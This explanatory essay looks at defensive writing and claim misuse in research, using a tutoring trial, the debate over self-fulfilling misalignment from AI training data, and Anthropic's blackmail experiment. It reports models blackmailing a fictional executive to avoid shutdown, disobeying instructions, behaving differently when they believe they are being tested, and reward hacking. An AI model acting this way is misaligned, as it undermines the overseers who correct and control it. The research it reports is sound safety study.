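# Defensive writing in research: guarding technical claims against misuse, and what it costs

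## What defensive writing is and whom it guards against

Defensive writing in research means choosing words, adding disclaimers or leaving things out to protect a text against hostile or careless use, beyond what its intended readers need. Authors do this when they expect someone to quote a true finding as evidence for a conclusion it does not support. People disagree about whether it works and whether it is worth the trouble it causes other readers.

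In an invented example, a team tests a computer program that tutors children in algebra. About 400 pupils in twelve schools take part, and half use the program for one term. All of them then take the same 100-point test. The team writes, "Pupils who used the program for one term scored no higher than pupils who did not." The sentence is true, and another education researcher would read it correctly. A publisher of printed textbooks then announces on its website, "Researchers find that computer tutoring does not work." The trial cannot show this, because it tested only one program in one subject for one term.

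Before publishing, the team could have guarded against this by adding the sentence "This trial does not show that computer tutoring is ineffective in general." It could also have put the limits in the finding itself, by writing "After one term, this program had changed average algebra scores by less than three points in either direction." Or it could have dropped the test scores and reported only how well the pupils liked the program.

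### What counts as defensive

The textbook publisher's announcement is a case of claim misuse, which means citing a research claim for a conclusion it does not support, either knowingly or because the conclusion is convenient. The publisher need not have lied. A marketing manager who hoped that tutoring programs would fail, and who stopped reading at the first agreeable sentence, has also misused the claim. A school that cites the trial as a reason not to buy this program for a one-term algebra course has not misused it, even if the team regrets the decision.

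A caveat states the limits of a result, such as its sample, setting or uncertainty. "All the pupils were between eleven and thirteen" is a caveat. A disclaimer states that a named conclusion does not follow from the text or is not the author's view. The team only needs to know its own trial to write a caveat, but to write a disclaimer it also has to guess how someone will interpret the trial.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Why Academics Stink at Writing* (2014), distinguishes hedging a claim from qualifying it. Hedging cushions the claim with words like "somewhat" or "apparently", while qualifying spells out the circumstances in which the claim does not hold. A caveat is a qualification in this sense. A hedge tells the reader little about the research and mostly leaves the author a way out.

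Most caveats are not defensive. Anyone who wants to use the tutoring trial, for example, needs to know how old the pupils were. A rough test is whether the author would have written the sentence if only the intended readers were going to see it. Outsiders will often find that test hard to apply, since one sentence can both inform those readers and guard against others. In the discussion under *Why defensive writing is bad for community epistemics*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, one commenter admits to writing defensively partly for accuracy, to convey the intended meaning by excluding others. The essay itself uses the term more narrowly, for writing that aims to stop readers from forming a bad impression of the author. But a claim can be misused without harming its author's reputation. The textbook publisher's announcement does not hurt the team's reputation and may even flatter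 the team, but the team still has reason to object because schools may give up programs that help.

### Three kinds of reader

Some readers misunderstand in good faith. A head teacher sees the finding and wonders whether to cancel a different reading program her school uses. The team can answer her question in one sentence.

Other misreadings start with a careless intermediary, such as a journalist half an hour from deadline or software that reduces twelve pages to three lines. A wrong conclusion doesn't particularly benefit either one, but both may leave out the limits of the finding when they pass it on.

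The bad-faith reader wants a usable quotation and does not care what the author meant. The textbook publisher is one.

The team's disclaimer will affect these people very differently. It can change a reader's conclusion only if the reader sees it, understands it, and cares more about being right than about having the quotation. The head teacher meets all three conditions. The journalist may never get to a disclaimer on page nine, or may cut it for space, so with intermediaries its position probably matters more than its wording. Someone who copies the sentence stating the finding will also copy a limit written into it ("after one term, this program"), but not a disclaimer several pages later. The textbook publisher can read the disclaimer, understand it, and still leave it off the website. The people he misleads are mostly good-faith readers who would have heeded it, but they never open the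 paper.

A disclaimer may still do some good against him indirectly, if someone takes the trouble to use it. A teacher who doubts the announcement can look up the paper, find the sentence and post it in reply. But a defence against one bad-faith reader can also give another something to use. If the team adds that one term may be too short for a benefit to appear, the company that sells the program can advertise that the researchers admit their trial was too short. Pinker observes that an adversary unscrupulous enough to look for the least charitable reading will find an opening even in heavily hedged prose.

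### Four defences and what each could cost

A caveat or disclaimer takes the author a few minutes to add and each reader a few seconds to read. But a finding can be misread in many ways. People could read the tutoring trial as a judgment on all software, all school subjects, the teachers or the education budget, and a team that disclaimed all of these would make its result hard to find. A commenter on *Ruling Out Everything Else*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about preventing misunderstanding, says that as clarifications accumulate, some readers may hold to the first statement regardless of what follows, while others keep only the last. With enough clarifications, the commenter adds, all meanings may seem equally likely, or several incompatible ones may stand out. A disclaimer may also introduce some readers to the misreading it is meant to prevent.

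Defensive writing by some authors also puts pressure on the rest. A commenter on the effective altruism essay complains of an "arms race of humble writing", in which a plainly stated idea looks worse next to modestly stated ones. Disclaimers could have a similar effect. Once most papers on tutoring software carry one, a paper without it could begin to look like an endorsement of whatever the others disown.

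**Rewording or weakening the claim** can mean making it more exact or making it vaguer. The team may write a more exact sentence, as with "less than three points in either direction", which is slightly harder to read but gives the intended reader more information. Pinker likewise recommends replacing the slogan that democracies do not fight wars with the size of the effect, for instance that democracies in the twentieth century were half as likely to fight one another as autocracies were. The team could instead write "The evidence on computer tutoring remains mixed", which is of little use to either the textbook publisher or the head teacher. As the essayist Paul Graham (2020) points out in *How to Write Usefully*, it is easy to be correct by being vague, but such a statement gives the reader no information. If the team weakens the claim far enough, it is underclaiming, which means describing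 a system or result as weaker than the evidence shows. The text is then inaccurate, and people who rely on it will make mistakes.

A companion document, such as a page of questions and answers published beside the paper, lets the team address likely misreadings in plain language without cluttering the paper. The team can also revise the page when a new misuse appears. Writing and updating it takes time, and it helps only those who open it. A textbook publisher will not link to it, but a hurried journalist might well prefer it to the paper, in which case it could do more to prevent misreadings by intermediaries than any sentence in the paper would.

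**Leaving the claim out** is the only defence that reliably stops a bad-faith reader from quoting it, but it also withholds the finding from everyone else. Schools keep buying a program that did nothing for algebra scores in a term. Another team may spend a year repeating the trial. Anyone who averages the published trials will overestimate the program's effect, because the disappointing trial is missing. If the omission later comes to light, the textbook publisher can attack the research more effectively than he could have by quoting the claim. However, the intended reader may lose almost nothing when the writer cuts a flippant aside or a speculative last paragraph.

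### Misusing a claim and misusing a technique

Debates about "misuse of research" usually concern people who do harm with a method that a paper teaches. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for that problem, limited to "direct, intentional use of the technology". They ask whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and have the skill to apply it, and on whether a remedy exists and how difficult it is to spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, but nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which criminals exploited when they imitated a chief executive over the telephone. Partly for this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security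 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Misusing a claim takes less than misusing a method. The voice fraud needed a working speech generator and people able to run it, whereas the textbook publisher needs only a sentence with a researcher's name attached. Withholding computer code may therefore slow down a fraudster, but it does not affect a misquotation, and a disclaimer does nothing to stop a fraud.

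### The case for writing defensively and the case against

Supporters of defensive writing hold that authors can foresee a good deal of misuse and prevent it with little effort. *Ruling Out Everything Else* contains the fullest version of the argument. It argues that readers will interpret the same sentence in different ways, and that a writer with some experience can predict the most common interpretations. The writer should then rule out the misreadings that are most likely, most serious or most charged, and one technique is to imagine that the published text has made matters worse and ask what happened. The list need not be long. A commenter who has written book prefaces for the forum says that when a colleague asked what people would wrongly assume, there were usually two to four things to list.

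Part of the argument is about timing. If an author distinguishes her view from similar but disreputable ones at the outset, readers take this as clarity, but the same words sound like backpedalling after an uproar. The essay concedes that a bare "I don't mean that" often fails. The closer the unwanted reading is to the intended one, and the more strongly the audience feels about it, the more the author must do to show the difference. A single sentence will rarely be enough when the two are very close.

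The essayist offers some evidence that writers can predict their readers. In about thirty disputes over what a phrase had conveyed, the essayist claimed that more than 70% of relevant people would take it a certain way. The other party contested this about four times, and informal polls supported the essayist in three of those cases. This is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny and self-reported, and the polls measured how people ordinarily understand a phrase, so they are weak evidence about readers who want to misunderstand. Pinker reaches a similar view by considering an author's duty. Where there is a reasonable chance that readers will mistake a statistical tendency for an absolute law, he says, a responsible writer anticipates the error and qualifies the claim.

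Opponents reply that disclaimers burden every honest reader while determined misusers ignore them. The AI researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025) under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, gave a similar reason for declining a disclaimer that a reader had proposed, although he then added a shorter one. The argument is stronger against bad-faith readers like the textbook publisher, who wanted a quotation rather than an understanding of one trial, and had many trials to choose from. If this team guards its sentence against misuse, he can quote another from the same paper or from a different one, so the team's effort moves the misuse without reducing it.

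Defensive writing also burdens people who would never have misused the claims. One commenter on the LessWrong essay doubts that a writer can count on getting more than about five words across, and says that family members have taken laborious attempts to rule out every wrong meaning as a sign of stress, which created an air of emergency. Another thinks that only people of fairly high standing can use the method, since others lose their listeners before they get to the clarification. An author who drafts with enemies in mind may also have less attention left for the subject.

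Supporters and opponents of the same disclaimer could both be right, because they tend to have different readers in mind. Supporters think of the head teacher and the journalist, while opponents think of the textbook publisher. Whether the disclaimer is worth including therefore depends largely on how the harm is divided among these readers, which an author seldom knows before publication, and on how much caveats change what people believe or print, which experiments can test.

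## A disclaimer for an essay on AI training data

On 2 March 2025, Alex Turner posted an essay under the name TurnTrout. In the comments, he refused a disclaimer and then added a shorter one. Both sides gave their reasons in a brief exchange. Nobody pointed to an actual misuse of the essay, so they were arguing about hypothetical readers, as authors usually must.

### What Turner claimed

Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was writing about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Developers train these models in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a collection that includes much of the public internet. During post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant, for instance by rewarding helpful and honest answers. The pretraining collection includes many novels, papers and blog posts about AI systems that deceive people or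 seize power. A model that has learned to predict these texts may behave like the AIs in them when it is told to answer as an AI. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

Turner's evidence included an analysis using influence functions, which estimate which training documents contributed most to a particular answer. When a model said it preferred to keep running, the most influential document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, found that the next document was a story about a man too weak to crawl away from a snake. A model could therefore learn the idea of self-preservation from stories with no AI in them, and removing HAL from the training data might change little.

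*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a cleaner demonstration of the mechanism. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The closest thing to a real case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company disclosed that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own papers, probably because the model had trained on the paper's public transcripts. It even mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from the paper's fictional scenario. But Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was likely real.

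In the essay he asked for research in three steps, each depending on encouraging results from the one before: measure existing models, compare remedies on small ones, then have a large company try them at scale. Developers could filter out text about misaligned AIs or add more text about well-behaved ones. They could label documents as good or bad examples during training, a method called conditional pretraining. They could give the assistant a separate identity, marked by a special word without the usual associations, or use gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen documents to one part of its network. Developers could apply all of these remedies without anyone having to write less.

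### The exchange

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, commented that he agreed with the claims but would feel a lot better if Turner added a prominent disclaimer. He drafted one of about a hundred words, in which he granted that developers should experiment with removing "doomy" text from training data, but said this did not mean people were wrong to produce it. He added that nobody should assume AIs will be aligned if people just believe it hard enough, and that people must be able to discuss openly how AIs could be misaligned. He argued for intervening in the AIs rather than in human discourse.

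Turner replied that this was too much defensive writing for his taste. He said some people would always misunderstand him if it was politically useful to them, however many disclaimers he added. He pointed out that he hadn't suggested any interventions on what people write, though he granted that someone who saw only the essay's image might think he had. He said he might add a lighter note, but thought it probably wouldn't reach the people Kokotajlo was worried about.

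He also objected to what the draft said. He thought it was an empirical question whether people should have produced the text. If the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about it, then public discussion does some harm. He guessed that AI risk is worth talking about, but saying so in bold type would suggest more confidence than he had. In a footnote, he added that a lot of speculation about doom was misleading and low quality, and that the world would have been better without it, for reasons unrelated to training data.

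Turner then added a disclaimer anyway, under the heading "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He wrote that he did not think AI pessimists should stop sharing their opinions. He also did not think self-censorship would be large enough to make a difference among the trillions of other tokens, the small pieces of text from which a model learns. The note is 44 words long, including its heading.

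Kokotajlo thanked him and said he expected some people to use Turner's ideas as "a sort of cheap rhetorical cudgel" against "silly doomers", by saying that the real problem with AI was the doomers' own speculation. He had a stake in this, because a month after Turner's essay appeared, his organization, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a long scenario in which a misaligned AI tries to make its successor loyal to itself. In 2026, Elon Musk's response to Anthropic's explanation of one of its experiments gave a much more public reason for the same fear.

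### Whether Turner's reasons hold

A disclaimer may help some readers even if others will misread an essay whatever its author does. Turner's own reply mentions one reader it might help, a person who saw only the image. That person gains nothing from misunderstanding it, and a short note with a clear heading is brief enough for someone in a hurry. A note would probably not deter the people who wanted to use the essay as a cudgel, but some of those they tried to persuade might look at the essay for themselves and see the note.

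One later comment gives a small hint of how such a reader might respond. Months after the exchange, a commenter called Darkness argued in the same thread that people who discuss misalignment have a responsibility to keep their text away from the programs that collect training data, for example by changing settings on their websites. This puts a duty on writers but leaves them free to write, which fits the heading of Turner's note. A single comment cannot show that the note had any effect.

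Turner's objection to the content is stronger. An author can say that a conclusion does not follow from his essay, but he needs separate evidence to say that the conclusion is false. Kokotajlo's draft included both a denied inference and a claim about the world. In saying that the findings did "not mean" people should have kept quiet, it only denied an inference. But it also recommended where to intervene, and that recommendation could be wrong if the effect proved strong and developers ignored it. Turner called the whole matter an empirical question, which treated the denied inference as a claim about the world too. He could have written "Nothing here shows that people were wrong to publish such text" without any further evidence.

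The note he did write has some of the same problem. Its heading comes close to the recommendation in Kokotajlo's draft. Its last sentence, about the trillions of tokens, is the kind of empirical claim he had been reluctant to make, though he softened it with "I don't think". The Claude 4 case is some evidence against that claim, because transcripts from one paper were apparently enough to change a model's behaviour, at least for a while and when the transcripts were about a model of the same name.

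The note also differed from what Kokotajlo had asked for. He wanted Turner to say that people had not been wrong to write about AI risk, but Turner wrote that they should not stop. Turner also left out the warning against trying to make AIs behave well by believing that they will, and the most important reason in the draft, which was that people need open discussion to find out how AIs could go wrong. He argued instead that silence would achieve nothing. Someone could agree with the whole note and still think that the pessimists had done harm, though too little to be worth stopping. Kokotajlo was still pleased with it, so perhaps he mainly wanted Turner to show which side of the question he was on.

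Another commenter, Martin Randall, wrote that he was glad Turner had concluded in the comments that the writing had not been a mistake. Turner had only guessed that AI risk was worth talking about and said that pessimists should not stop. Randall, a friendly reader, had turned this into a firmer conclusion within a few weeks, which lends some support to Turner's caution about bold type.

### Randall's three worlds

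Randall thought the claim Turner had hesitated over was fairly safe. He found it hard to think of a scenario in which writing about misaligned AIs was a mistake, and he described three possible worlds to show why.

In the first case, training on unfiltered human text almost never produces a misaligned AI, so people who wrote about misaligned AIs wasted their time but did no harm. In the second, training on unfiltered text can produce misaligned AIs for many reasons. Developers then need to know about the risk so they can stop training on such text, and they can learn of it only if somebody talks about misaligned AIs. In the third, human text is very safe except for text about misalignment, which is very dangerous.

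Silence would have been the better policy only if text about misalignment were the sole danger. Randall argued that even then, silence stopped being an option once somebody released a work like *2001*, because the training data then contained a hazard, and people had to discuss it to remove it.

The argument treats the danger as either present or absent. Turner had described a case in which the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about it. If each additional batch of text makes models slightly worse, the next thousand stories would still do harm even though *2001* already exists. Randall's harmless world also leaves out the possibility that misalignment arises mainly in post-training, in which case people who wrote about it were not wasting their time. It would help to know how much additional text of this kind changes a model, but as of March 2025 nobody had measured that in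 a controlled way.

### Turner's later standard for authors

Four months after the exchange, TurnTrout (2025) took what looks at first like a stricter line in *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly*. He criticised the habit of excusing wrong claims by saying that the author had been "sloppy" and meant something else. His example was a paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that an AI trained by rewards goes on trying to maximise reward after its training ends. Turner thought this was wrong, and a friend told him that the authors had meant something narrower.

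Turner answers that people who take the published words at face value will change their beliefs just as much as if the author had meant them. Turner himself was confused on a similar point as a doctoral student and spent thousands of hours proving theorems he now considers interesting but misguided. He argues that when a member of the intended audience reads carefully and charitably and is still confused, the author should accept some of the responsibility and clarify. He also says that an author cannot defend against every misinterpretation.

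This mostly fits with what Turner told Kokotajlo. In March he gave up on readers who gain by misunderstanding, which is consistent with his taking responsibility in July for readers who make an honest effort. His July rule also applies once somebody is confused. Kokotajlo was only predicting that others would be, so Turner did more than his later rule would have required when he added a note.

In March Turner defended himself partly by saying that he had proposed no change to what people write. That defense conflicts with his position in July that an author's intention stops mattering at publication and that what counts is what the words convey. The essay on training data urges developers to avoid "creating evil AI because some folks worried that AI would be evil". A good-faith reader could easily take this as blaming the people who worried, and one commenter, Max H, complained that it caricatured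 what others had written about misalignment. If Turner had instead written "because developers never checked what their training data was teaching", the sentence would have placed responsibility on the people he wanted to act, and anyone who quoted it would have had to quote that part too. This would probably have done more than the note did to keep the essay from being used as a cudgel.

Commenters on the July essay warned against asking too much of authors. The researcher Neel Nanda compared communication to searching a tree of possible meanings, in which a writer uses words to close off branches and has to decide which ones matter. Another commenter, Jozdien, thought it wasn't feasible to guard against every reading, since some objections arise only years after publication. Both points are fair, but authors should still address misreadings that are foreseeable and concern the main claim,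 like the one Kokotajlo described.

### What the scenario writers said

Later in 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, answered critics who said that such scenarios should not be written. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on how a model turns out. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not much like the Terminator. The organisation expects post-training to matter even more as companies have models practise on hard problems, and thinks that this practice, rather than fiction, will teach models to seek power and to treat instructions as obstacles.

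The essay treats an experiment at Anthropic as the best contrary evidence. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents that described it as constantly "reward hacking", which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. They trained another version on documents that described it as never doing so. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. But the researchers had added the documents by fine-tuning, a form of further training that makes them far more salient than they would be among billions of web pages. Even simple post-training then removed most of the effect.

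The rest of their case holds even if they are wrong about pretraining. They say that one more story adds very little to the training data, and that it does much more good by making people think about the future of AI than harm by influencing models. If the problem proves real, they favour cleaning the training data, because nobody could get everyone to stop talking about alignment. They also argue that if bad examples make models worse, good examples should make them better, and they ask why the people who believe in the effect are not working on that.

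The "drop in the ocean" argument is weaker than it sounds, since every writer can make it and the training data is made up of what they all write. In a footnote, the writers report that an expert they consulted was more concerned about papers that name a specific model, because a later model may identify with it. This seems to have happened with Claude 4. Their point about remedies is better, and it does not depend on how strong the effect is. The group can also link to the reply, as a companion to the scenario, whenever the accusation comes up.

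### The pretraining study

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) acknowledge Turner's essay as one influence on *Alignment Pretraining*, which reports what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They pretrained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than leading commercial models have. The models had the same design and differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

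The researchers trained the baseline model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For a second model, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, including fiction about hostile machines, and replaced it with other text. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the web data. They trained further models on the unfiltered text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in the style of news stories, research papers, science fiction and other genres. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose either the misaligned action or the aligned one.

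The researchers then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which they based on a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over. Finally, they gave the models identical post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

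| What the model read about AI | Matched scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Matched scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs added only at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

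The last column gives the scores when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The largest result in the main comparison is the fall from 45% to 9% when the researchers added text about aligned AIs. The effect carried over to held-out scenarios and persisted after post-training, when the baseline still scored about 24 points higher. The AI Futures Project had said this should happen if the hypothesis were true. The result fits less well with their view that post-training largely settles how a model behaves, although the post-training here was light. Tice and colleagues did not use the reinforcement learning that large companies now rely on, and their safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material rather than AIs deceiving their developers.

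The results for text about misaligned AIs are harder to interpret. When the researchers spread this text throughout training, it raised the score by about six points on the matched scenarios and made no difference on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on it scored better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, but they do not claim to understand the effect. When they added such text only at the end of training, the score rose to 73.5% and stayed above the baseline after post-training.

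These numbers bear on Randall's worlds. The model trained on very little text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the matched scenarios, so text about misalignment is probably not the only danger. Adding more such text could still make a model worse, even though *2001* and everything else were already in the data. The timing mattered a great deal, and the developer decides what a model is trained on last. That is a good reason to act on training rather than on conversation, and a better one than Turner could give when he wrote his note.

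The study has obvious limits, most of which the researchers list. They trained each model only once because of the expense, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a capable system would do with real tools. The synthetic documents also resembled the test, which may help explain why they worked so much better than the stories about friendly AIs that the researchers tried as an alternative.

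### How the researchers guarded their findings

*Alignment Pretraining: AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment* uses brackets to fit both directions of the effect into one word. The brackets are lost when someone reads the title aloud, which leaves something very close to the cudgel that Kokotajlo described. In the abstract, Tice and colleagues write that discussion of AI "contributes to misalignment" and that adding documents about misaligned AIs leads to a "notable increase" in misaligned behaviour, but in the body of the paper they call the same increase modest. They also say in the abstract that the effects persist through post-training. For text about misaligned AIs, the claims of a notable increase and of persistence hold when the text comes late in training, but not in the paper's main comparison. The abstract is therefore least careful about the result that a critic of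 AI pessimists would most want to quote.

Neither the abstract nor the discussion contains a statement like the one Kokotajlo asked Turner for. In the paper's most direct disclaimer, near the end, the researchers warn developers not to take the findings as evidence that this kind of pretraining alone makes systems robustly safe. This guards against a different and arguably more dangerous misreading, overconfidence in the method.

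Any protection against people using *Alignment Pretraining* to discourage writing about misaligned AI comes from its findings and recommendations. *Alignment Pretraining* addresses its advice to people who train models. The 2026 preprint asks them to "consider" pretraining for alignment, while the abstract in the listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends it outright. Neither version asks anyone to stop writing. In the experiments, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the good examples often showed an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it. The remedy therefore includes a good deal of text about misalignment, which makes the paper awkward to cite in favour of silence. The researchers think filtering may still be wise for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, but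 that too is a decision for developers.

A more exact statement of the finding might have protected it better than any disclaimer. The blocklist removed research, news and fiction about AI together, so the study cannot show whether safety researchers, novelists or journalists contributed to the baseline's score. "Removing most text about AI, fiction included, lowered the score from 45% to 31%" is longer than "discussion of AI contributes to misalignment", but it is more informative and would be hard to use against one group of writers.

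PulseAugur, an automated news service, shows what can happen to the looser wording. Its summary, *AI alignment discourse may create self-fulfilling misalignment, study finds*, was written by Google's Gemini model. The headline mentions only the harmful direction. According to the summary, the study matters because it suggests that public discussion of AI safety could paradoxically produce the misalignments people fear. Most of this reading is already in the paper's title, so no political motive was needed to arrive at it.

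Corrections can get lost in the same way. When Tice and colleagues posted a first account of the study in December 2025, they reported that ordinary further training wiped out most of the benefit of post-training in the baseline model, which they called a significant concern. They then repeated the test with about a hundred times more data, and the pattern disappeared. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", but the original claim is still in the main text above it.

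Kokotajlo's fear has not come true everywhere. Transformer's article opens with the provocative version of the idea, that people may be accidentally teaching AI to turn against them. Further down, it says that nobody could purge the internet of such stories and that companies will bear most of the burden of fixing the problem. Turner's note makes the same point, although the journalist had also spoken to Turner and may never have needed to read the note.

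## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and its later explanation

In May 2026, fourteen months after Turner posted his essay, people did begin to blame AI pessimists for a model's behaviour, at least in jest. They were responding to Anthropic's new explanation of why its Claude models had blackmailed a fictional executive in a test it published in 2025. Readers had already drawn two opposite conclusions from that test. Anthropic published caveats with both the test and the explanation, so it is possible to trace which caveats later accounts kept and who dropped the others.

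### The test

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes an experiment set in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. A language model played "Alex", an AI agent that could read all of the company's email and send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. From the emails, the model could learn that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut it down and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook.

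The researchers then removed the alternatives to blackmail by implying in the emails that employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor would agree with Kyle. They also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They ran the finished scenario 100 times on each of 16 models, seven of them versions of Claude. In a second version, they gave the model no goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities.

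| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflicting goal and a replacement | Blackmail rate with a replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
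| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% of runs to 37%, so it still often disobeyed a direct instruction.

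They also asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being evaluated. The researchers thought that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce higher blackmail rates, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

### Where Anthropic put the caveats

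Anthropic states several important limits near the top of its write-up. The opening highlights say that models turned to blackmail when it was "the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and that the researchers had not seen this behaviour in real use. A note at the start of the introduction adds that everything happened in controlled simulations. Anthropic admits much later, after the full chart of results, that the researchers had tuned the prompts.

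The researchers discuss the limits in most detail at the end, where they explain that they forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. They also mention a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. The model had received a short set of emails that prominently featured an affair, and may have used the affair because it was there. They add that nothing in the research suggested that models tend to blackmail spontaneously.

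Someone who copied the report's definition of agentic misalignment and its first chart would come away with a more alarming result than someone who copied the highlights. The researchers define agentic misalignment as models "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions, and they attribute the blackmail to deliberate strategic reasoning. The first chart includes only five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or higher. The four models with rates of 15% or less appear only in the full chart further down.

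At least one large news outlet did report the early limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenarios were simulated, that the models would normally refuse harmful requests, and that Anthropic had emphasised that it set up the tests to force the model's hand. All of these points appear before the final section.

Joseph Reagle's blog post *Claude is HAL*, subtitled "AI blackmail and murder", was less careful. It mentioned that Anthropic had used scenarios, but concluded that current models "would harm people" and that more advanced models were more likely to do it. The second claim doesn't fit the table very well, since Claude Sonnet 3.6 blackmailed more often than either of its successors, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The "murder" came from a separate scenario, which Anthropic had called "extremely contrived", in which the model could cancel an emergency call for a trapped executive.

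### A warning and a staged scare

Some coverage made it sound as though Claude had blackmailed its customers. Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *‘Maybe me too’*, had a headline about Claude "learning to blackmail users". Her first sentence mentions an experiment, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think that Claude had threatened real customers. She also attributed the results to Claude alone, although nine of the sixteen models came from other companies. Anthropic's own report had already used similar wording, saying that Opus 4 "blackmailed the user 96% of the time", although the victim was a fictional character.

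Others cited the same test as evidence that AI companies manufacture scares. Futurism's *Blame Game* charges that the more threatening a problem the industry can "cook up", the sooner it can sell its own solutions. Critics who say this can quote a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The software developer Simon Willison posted the remark in March 2026 (Willison, 2026).

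That is good evidence about why Anthropic chose blackmail rather than something duller, but it is not evidence that the company faked the result. Anthropic described how it had tuned the prompts, and it released the code and invited others to repeat the work. The test was staged like a crash test, except that engineers crash cars at speeds people really drive, while Anthropic thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would ever occur.

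In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) makes a more careful criticism, arguing that researchers build human qualities into a test before they measure anything. They call the system an "agent" and compare it to a trusted employee who turns against the company. In her view, this vocabulary presupposes the agency they later report as a discovery. She would rather describe the system as a process that generates text than as a character who wants something.

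The Next Web (2026) argued that it makes no difference to Kyle whether the threat in his inbox came from a genuine wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one. That is right about the harm a real email would do, but the experiment did not establish whether a model would send such an email outside a test.

Anthropic had to stress how artificial the blackmail scenario was to stop people from thinking that Claude threatens its customers. But anyone who wanted to accuse the company of staging a scare could then quote its own description, so it could hardly have written a caveat that satisfied both audiences.

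### Three versions of the explanation

On 8 May 2026 Anthropic published three versions of its explanation. The longest was a technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also published a shorter account for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, and a short thread on X. The Indian Express quoted the thread's main sentences in *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

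| | Technical post | Public post | Statement on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main cause | "gaps in our safety training", which left the model to fall back on its pretraining | The pretrained model, which later training was "failing to sufficiently discourage" | "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" |
| The part played by stories | The model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories" | Good stories appear as part of the remedy | No separate mention of fiction |
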